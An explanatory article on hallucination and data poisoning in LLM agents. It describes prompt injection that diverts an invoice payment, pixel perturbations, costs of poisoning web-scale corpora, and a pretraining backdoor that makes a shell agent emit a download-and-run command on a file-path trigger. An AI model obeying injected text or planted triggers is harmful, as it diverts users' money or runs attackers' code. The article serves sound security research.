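# Hallucination and data poisoning in LLM agents: the model, its few-shot examples and its images

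## What an agent reads and how that data can be corrupted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. An LLM agent is a system in which an LLM chooses actions, such as tool calls, mouse clicks or commands, and ordinary software carries them out. People use agents to write code, answer email and pay bills. An agent can act on false information because its model made something up, which researchers call hallucination. It can also do so because somebody tampered with the model's training data or with what the agent reads while working. The best-known form of tampering is data poisoning, which means placing corrupted material in data that a model will train on or an agent will later retrieve.

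### One invoice

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay an invoice that is open on the screen. The agent works in a loop, which *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides into eight stages: it takes in the request, retrieves records, reasons, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result and reviews its own output before starting again. Simple agents skip some of these stages. The agent's choice of whom to pay depends on three kinds of data, and someone can corrupt any of them: the images it receives, the worked examples in its prompt, and what its model learned in training.

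A screen-reading agent gets most of its information about the invoice from an image. In the tests in *SEAM* (2026), most agents receive a full screenshot, the page's address and a list of the buttons and fields they can use at each turn. The list leaves out body text, so these agents can read an email or a client record only in the screenshot. To get the payee's name and account number from the bookkeeper's invoice, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) has to read them correctly from pixels.

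The prompt, which is everything the model receives for one decision, may also include demonstrations, or few-shot examples, which are worked examples from which the model infers how to do the task. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that receives a demonstration along with the instruction and the screenshots. The demonstration is an earlier run of the same or a similar task, split into subtasks that each have a goal, a test for completion and a sequence of actions. For an invoice, the actions might be to open the vendor list, compare the account numbers and enter the amount, and anyone who can edit the demonstration can remove the comparison step.

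*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) contains a test case of this sort, although the attacker edits written guidance instead of a worked example. An agent has to flag fraudulent invoices. The attacker leaves the user's request unchanged but adds a note to the agent's working files that explains away mismatched bank account numbers on several pages as leftovers from a bank migration. The attacker also edits the agent's skill file to make consulting the note part of its routine.

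The agent learns everything else in training, including what an invoice looks like, where the payee's name usually appears, and whether an urgent note is normal or suspicious. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) classifies it as long-term memory, along with outside stores that the agent searches, and classifies the current prompt as working memory. An attacker's changes to long-term memory persist in later sessions.

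Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, tested a payment like this on an open-source banking assistant. Their invoice came from a vendor named Contoso Ltd and reached the assistant through a tool, not a screenshot. An automated attack service wrote a note on the invoice meant to divert the money to someone named Alice. In one run, the assistant picked Alice as the payee and specified a payment method. It then asked the user to confirm, as its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) required, and the run ended with no money moved.

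### How a model comes to know things

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to improve the predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers get that much text by scraping the web, where attackers can also write, and there is too much of it to read carefully. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and put new content there before anyone downloads it.

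Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Often, people first write example answers for the system to imitate. Others then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. These datasets are far smaller and cleaner than the pretraining text, but they may draw on many contributors, any of whom could be hostile. Post-training also does not reliably remove behaviour planted earlier. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such behaviour survived both fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) and additional safety training.

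In-context learning lets a model adapt to a task from the examples in its prompt without changing its weights. After seeing three invoices with their correct ledger entries, it will usually handle a fourth in the same way. When a developer writes the prompt by hand, removing the examples removes the effect. But many agents fill part of the prompt from a memory store, a collection of records kept from earlier sessions, and a bad record there can come back every time a similar task does.

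### Telling the terms apart

A hallucination is a claim that the model states as fact and that neither its input nor the world supports. It may contradict the input, for example when the agent reports 1,400 euros from an invoice that shows 4,100. It may also go beyond the input, for example when the agent supplies a tax number that appears nowhere on the page and belongs to nobody. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input can neither support nor refute it. One of its extrinsic examples is a model describing the stock of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop.

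Researchers disagree about whether the definition of hallucination should include conflicts with real-world facts. Bang and colleagues want to measure hallucination only against the input and the training data. By their definition, a model whose training stopped in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Two often-cited surveys from 2023, by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, also count conflicts with real-world facts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures. The narrow definition suits a developer who wants to know whether a model has absorbed its data. The wider one is more useful to the bookkeeper, because an error caused by outdated training data also sends money to the wrong place.

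Hallucination and the attacks differ in whether there is an adversary, when the adversary acts, and whether the effect outlasts the session. Hallucination needs no adversary. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an error that often arises spontaneously within the agent, at any stage from reasoning to memory.

Data poisoning requires an adversary to act early and then wait. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data, but security researchers also apply it to an agent's memory. In both cases, the effect lasts until someone retrains the model or deletes the record. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) criticize the loose use of the term even within training. Some authors use it only for attackers who supply bad data to a victim. Others include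 attackers who alter the training procedure and hand over a finished model, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be an odd string of letters, a topic or a sentence structure. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload (writers on prompt injection often use that word for the injected text). Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker can also poison a model so that it misbehaves on ordinary inputs without a trigger. A backdoor is harder to find than this kind of poisoning because the model should perform normally when the trigger is absent. The backdoor stays in the model's weights from session to session.

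In a prompt injection, an agent reads content that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. This works because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The note on the Contoso invoice is an indirect injection because a third party supplied it. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic AI Security* that in a direct injection, the user is the attacker. In both cases, the attacker needs no access to training, and the effect normally ends with the session unless the agent saves something.

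An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that causes an error the attacker has chosen. An attacker with white-box access (access to the model's weights) can calculate which pixels to change. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's responses, and must either probe the model with queries or build the image on another model and hope it also works on the target. The attack happens while the model is in use and does not change its weights.

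### Two cases that strain the definitions

If an attacker publishes web pages giving a false bank account for a real vendor, and a model trained on those pages later states the account number as fact, the training data has been poisoned. If the number comes up whenever anyone asks about the vendor, Vassilev and colleagues would call this targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a small set of inputs, rather than a backdoor. Whether it is also a hallucination depends on the definition. Bang and colleagues say that output with support anywhere in the training data "is not considered hallucination". Under the wider definition it is one, because the number matches neither the invoice nor the vendor's real account. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) names contaminated training data as one possible cause of hallucination. That seems the sensible way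 to relate the two terms, with poisoning as the cause and hallucination as the resulting false output. The distinction matters when checking answers, because a comparison with the training text would pass the false account number, while a comparison with the vendor's own records would catch it.

An attacker can adjust the pixels of an invoice so that any person reads "Contoso" and the agent reads "Alice". This is an adversarial perturbation rather than data poisoning, since nobody touched the training data and the agent should read a clean copy of the invoice correctly. It is clearer to say that the perturbation induced a false claim than to call the output a hallucination. The output contradicts the input as a person sees it, as an intrinsic hallucination would, but Lin and colleagues describe hallucination as typically starting inside the agent, and this error came from outside. If the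 attacker had instead printed an instruction to pay Alice on the invoice, that would be prompt injection through an image. If the agent saves the misreading in its memory store, where later sessions will retrieve it, the attacker has also poisoned the store.

The wrong payee does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, whatever the error is called. Somebody can still check a chatbot's answer before paying, but an agent may make the transfer itself, log it as correct and reconcile next month's accounts against that log. Lin and colleagues give three reasons for the greater harm: agents have more kinds of error, the errors pass through more steps, and they end in real actions. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) stress in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* that some of those actions are irreversible. In the Contoso run, a request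 for confirmation came between the false belief and the payment.

### What an attacker has to control

The three layers ask different things of an attacker.

| Layer | What the attacker must control | When the attacker acts | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Some public web text that a developer will scrape, or part of a post-training dataset | Before or during training | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
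| Few-shot examples | An entry in a shared example set or memory store | Before the task | As long as the entry stays |
| Multimodal inputs | A picture on a page that the agent will open | Before or during the task | Usually one session |

Anyone can post text on the public web, but an attacker cannot be sure that a developer will collect it or that it will survive filtering. A picture on a web page works sooner, but it reaches only the agents that open the page. To add an entry to a shared store, the attacker needs some way to write to it, but the entry can then affect every agent that draws on the store.

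Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 likewise sort threats by the component they target, because defences are applied to components. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to sorting by type of attack because it groups threats that need different defences. For example, a numerical perturbation of the model's input and a poisoned document in its memory both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first needs a defence in the model and the second needs one in the memory system. Chu sorts 116 papers by seven components and four time spans: one model call, one session, several sessions, and a slower class that includes attacks stored in the model's weights. Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence. Chu did the sorting alone, so the individual counts are approximate.

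Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers and found 3.9 on attacks for every one on defences. About 66% concerned perception, the component that takes in prompts and images, and 4.7% concerned action. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and report that most attacks target reasoning and the selection of actions. The reviews probably differ largely because the teams counted different things. A prompt injection, for example, enters through perception but does its damage when the agent chooses what to do. Sorting attacks by component helps a designer decide where to put a control, but an attack may not stay in the component where it began.

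### Reading an attack success rate

Most experiments on these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. These rates usually can't be compared across studies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an example from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model, but the first drew 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the second drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392). When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unmodified harmful requests 50 times each at a high randomness setting, they reached 83% on a smaller model of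 the same family without any jailbreak prompt.

Studies also differ in what they count as success. Zhou and colleagues counted the Contoso run as a failure because they required a completed transaction to Alice. A study that counted the choice of payee would have scored it as a success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) applies two standards to AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants instructions in the tool outputs of simulated banking, travel and office agents. The strict standard requires the attacker's action with the right details, and the relaxed one also counts botched attempts. Under the default system prompt the attack success rate was zero, but some of that apparent resistance was inaction, because the agents had often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete.

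Then there is the judge, the person or program that marks each attempt. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

Two equally vulnerable systems can have different measured attack success rates even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose the true rate is 50% on each system and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, the measured rate is 46%.

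Benchmarks can also be flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in an AgentDojo task about paying a bill, the injected text had overwritten the payment details, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not complete the task. Benchmark results also go out of date. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran a standard AgentDojo banking attack against two current models with no defence in place and recorded no successes in 20 attempts on each. With so few attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail every time in about one such test in twenty. Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted the attack as successful in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs, but they used different agents, goals and attack tools, so the difference between the two studies doesn't show which agents are safer.

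## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes as the model and its pretraining corpus grow. Until recently, researchers usually expressed the attacker's effort as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of it. Large models looked fairly safe by this measure because developers train them on more text, so 0.1% soon comes to more documents than an outsider could plausibly plant.

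### The pretraining experiments

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. To separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual number of tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, which made 72 models.

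The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce random tokens after the phrase. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that gibberish is easy to measure right after pretraining, while a backdoor that inserts flaws into code can be measured reliably only after further training.

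The team measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 50 means roughly that the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

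The number of poisoned documents needed was near-constant across model sizes, but the effect varied somewhat. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, perplexity ended about 240 higher for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 higher for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the curves nearly coincide. The backdoor tended to appear once a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

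Gibberish might be a special case, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages at similar rates, whatever the share. More poisoned examples were needed when the team packed many of them into the same batches. A model adjusts its weights after each batch, and the team suspects that learning the behaviour takes a minimum number of separate adjustments.

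### Why a fixed count is a falling share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. At 20 tokens of training text per weight, their share of the corpus is

420,000 / (20 × number of weights).

Doubling the size of the model therefore halves the share. The table also shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of each corpus.

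| Corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 11 trillion tokens (estimate for 520 billion weights) | 0.000004% | about 6.5 million |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 13 billion weights. If about 250 poisoned documents are still enough at that scale, a larger corpus makes the attack easier, because it includes more websites where someone could leave poisoned text.

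Twenty times as much clean text fails to dilute the poison, perhaps partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out. Another plausible reason is that a rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in clean text, so adding more seldom counters what the model learned from the poisoned documents. More clean text does help against poisoning that damages a model generally. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text without any trigger and measured how much worse their models became at predicting ordinary text. This damage grew with the poisoned share ε roughly as a power law, Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and how long it trains.

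### The fine-tuning experiments

An attacker might instead contribute to a post-training dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

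They also fitted a formula to the German results. With n examples in the dataset, β of them poisoned, it is

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β).

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the outer exponent by a tenth and moves the rate closer to 1. Under the formula, increasing the dataset size n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their data too. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, mattered much more than the dataset's size. In datasets of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90.

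### Getting text into a corpus

In these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves, whereas an outsider would need another way to get it there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of buying expired domains that image datasets of the time still linked to. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each.

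Researchers were also still downloading the collections. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Separately, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on the altered copy. The model gave a targeted picture the attacker's label 60% of the time.

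For text, Carlini and colleagues looked at Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page. From past edit records, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate doesn't account for rate limits and bans. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so even a small fraction of that 6.5% would be more than 250 documents.

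The researchers warned the maintainers, and those of six image datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot's release to give volunteers time to correct it. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most pretraining text, is harder to protect because nobody has a trusted original to compare it with.

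When Anthropic published the 250-document result, it argued that the number was of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty had always been getting their pages into a training set. It noted that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. It also called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. That advantage only helps if the inspection finds 250 documents in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens.

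Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard inclusion actually is. Their attacker uses automated tools to post comments under other people's articles. They sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and, to avoid harming real sites, swapped their own text for existing comments in the saved copies. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. The chance that a comment ends up in the training data is the product of three rates:

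0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (extraction keeps the comment) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

That is a larger share of documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). The poison also had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the altered ones.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower rate and give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The 190,000 estimate could be too high or too low. It includes attempts on the 97% of pages that have no comments, and an attacker who skipped those would need to try only about 6,300. But fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had a form that accepted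 posts without an account, and some sites block bots in ways that a saved page does not show. The rate would also differ for developers who filter their data differently.

The target of 250 documents is less well supported than the inclusion rate. Graf and colleagues took it from the gibberish experiments, where a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens. Their own comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. Neither study tested whether a model could learn a backdoor from so little text.

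How much poison reaches a model also depends on its route and its kind. Outsiders can place text on other people's pages through advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. They also tested rewriting, where a language model rephrases web text as cleaner prose before training. Random characters of the kind used in gibberish attacks survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore remove nearly all of the poison that Souly and colleagues used, but leave most propaganda in place.

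### Harder behaviours and later training

Fendley and colleagues distinguish an attack's efficiency (how much data it has to poison) from its persistence (whether the effect survives further training). The 250-document result concerns efficiency for a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that making a 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish does not show that 250 documents could teach a far larger frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and Anthropic adds that the trend may not hold for larger models.

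Later work suggests that harder behaviours need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, in which the backdoor was a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. The count again mattered more than the share, but it was roughly ten times the number needed to switch GPT-3.5-turbo to German. This comparison is loose because the models and success thresholds differ. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no simple pattern across behaviours and model sizes, so a count measured for one behaviour on one model is a poor guide to others. For example, a backdoor that slanted the tone of answers took hold in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

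The attack's main weakness seems to be persistence, at least for simple backdoors. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by showing poisoned models German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know what to counter.

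The models that produced gibberish never went through post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites Souly and colleagues' study as evidence that such backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives it.

False beliefs also faded after ordinary instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When that text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning reduced the gap to 2.3 points.

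Hu and colleagues did put their models through full post-training, and they tested a backdoor that makes an agent run a command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make a model output gibberish, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, even with 32 tries at each prompt.

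## A command-line agent backdoored through its pretraining text

The 1.4% result was at the low end of Hu and colleagues' findings. With 200 times as much poison and a different trigger, their largest agent wrote the attacker's command for 92.7% of test requests, again with 32 tries per request. Their study is the first to plant a backdoor in pretraining text and find that it still works in an agent after full post-training.

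Earlier attacks on agents targeted stages after pretraining. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) covers attackers who poison the fine-tuning data, supply a base model that already contains a backdoor, or tamper with the environment in which a developer records an agent at work. Hu and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only add text to the pretraining corpus and does not know the model's architecture, the training recipe or the format in which the agent will receive requests.

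### From web text to shell commands

A command-line agent takes a request in ordinary language and answers with a command, which software then runs in a terminal. To build one, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, with poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. In the main experiments, these documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million. They seem to have averaged around 200 tokens each, which would make roughly half a million documents.

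Post-training had three stages, none of which contained poison. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe replies. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers about safety, without a separate scoring model. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks whose results a program could check. The team trained each combination of model size, trigger and poison design with three random seeds, which made 36 poisoned models, and trained one clean model of each size for comparison.

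The payload was a single command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The model memorizes the address, but the attacker can replace the script at any time, and so can choose what damage to do long after the agent is deployed. The attacker can't change the address, though, so the command fetches nothing once somebody blocks that address or takes down the server.

### Imitated conversations and stated rules

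Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two ways. In the older method, each document imitates a chat transcript in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Chat models receive conversations in a template that marks who is speaking, and an outsider can't know which template a developer will choose. The team therefore used 32 public templates and left out the one their own agent would use.

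The new method states the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. The documents look like changelogs, forum answers or pages from an operations manual. One is a programmer's note on a routine infrastructure fix, which mentions in passing that a certain path now calls for the install command. The note doesn't show anyone making a request or obeying one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents for both methods on 10,000 technical topics, so that the association would carry over to many situations.

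### A rare string and an ordinary file path

One trigger was a short string of odd punctuation that ordinary text never contains. To use it, an attacker has to get it into something the agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket. This resembles prompt injection, except that the string contains no instruction and would have no effect on an agent without the backdoor.

The other trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or were fellows there, and they invented all the paths. Many folders on a company's computers contain its name, so an employee who asks the agent for help may supply the trigger without knowing it. The attacker needs no access to the machine, and filtering out the trigger would break ordinary requests.

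The test requests included 982 paths that were not in the poison. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-weight model trained on stated rules produced the command for 92.0% of requests with these new paths and 92.2% of those with paths from the poison. It had evidently learned to respond to the company's name in a path rather than just memorizing a list of paths.

### Success after each stage of training

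The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of 32 answers contained the attacker's command, averaged over three runs. Poison made up 0.1% of tokens.

| Trigger | Weights | Stated rules: after pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Imitated conversations: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
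| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 0.3% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger. Hu and colleagues explain that a model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned the chat format of the test requests, so it rarely answers them with any command. Fine-tuning teaches it the format, and the model then produces the planted command as well as legitimate ones. DPO then changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning lowered the rare-string rates a little.

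Imitated conversations failed almost completely. With the rare string, their success rate stayed below 1% at every model size and training stage. With the file path, it reached 3.3% after fine-tuning and 3.8% after DPO in the model with 4 billion weights.

The attack succeeded more often in larger models, but results varied widely between runs. With the file-path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-weight models had final success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. The lowest rate for a 4-billion-weight model was 87.9%, so the effect of size looks real for that trigger. The effect is less certain for the rare string, where the highest success rate among the 1.7-billion-weight runs (9.4%) exceeded the lowest among the 4-billion-weight runs (3.8%).

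The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% at the largest size may not be due to the triggers alone, because the two tests used different kinds of request. The rare-string test used everyday shell tasks, such as checking when some files last changed, and the team excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing. The file-path test used setup requests, including one to set up storage servers with a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a much more natural response to that request than to a question about file dates.

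### Clean inputs and capability scores

The clean models never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary requests for shell commands. When the team removed the rare string from its own test tasks, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

These controls are thorough for the rare string but incomplete for the file path. Hu and colleagues describe no test with setup requests whose paths lack the company's name. The largest model might give the attacker's command to anyone who asks for a remote setup script. That would make the backdoor more dangerous but also much easier to notice.

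Capability tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the models poisoned with stated rules began their answer with the right command in 67.2% of shell tasks and matched the whole reference answer in 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. Exact match is a strict measure, since most shell tasks have several correct answers, but these are still weak agents by current standards.

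### One attempt and thirty-two attempts

Hu and colleagues call their main measure, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries, Pass@32. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − p)^32.

A backdoor that works 5% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%, chance of working at least once in 32 attempts. The paper also gives Pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. The next table shows both measures for the finished agents trained on stated rules, and its last column applies the formula to Pass@1.

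| Trigger | Weights | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Formula applied to Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | nearly 100% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 12% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44% |

The measured Pass@32 is always lower than the formula predicts because some requests trigger the backdoor much more often than others. In the largest models with the rare string, about nine in ten requests never produced the command in 32 tries. For the remaining tenth, the command appeared in roughly 17% of attempts (1.8% divided by 10.5%).

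The team prefers Pass@32 because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. But those users will send different requests, and Pass@32 repeats the same one. For 32 different requests with one attempt each, the last column is a better estimate, though a rough one because it is based on averages over three runs. By that estimate, Pass@32 understates what an attacker gains from many users. It overstates the risk to a person who makes a single request, which is Pass@1, or about one in two for the file path and under 2% for the rare string.

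Both figures measure how often the attacker's command appeared in the agent's answer, not how often it ran. The agent gave one answer to each request, and a program searched that answer for the command. A second language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the file-path commands and 93.7% of the rare-string commands would have worked if pasted into a terminal.

### Why stated rules might last longer

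Hu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of poison teach different things. An imitated conversation teaches the model to respond to a certain kind of message with a particular command. Clean fine-tuning then supplies thousands of conversations in which the assistant answers similar messages properly, and these can overwrite the poisoned response. A stated rule teaches something closer to a fact about which command to use in a given situation. Post-training shows the model how to use a terminal but never contradicts that fact, so the model can still draw on it when choosing a command. Stated rules also don't need to resemble the agent's chat template.

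They offer this as one possible explanation and report no direct test of it, such as asking the finished models what the paths are for. Greater variety might also account for part of the gap, since the stated rules came in 50 styles of document and the conversations in only 20.

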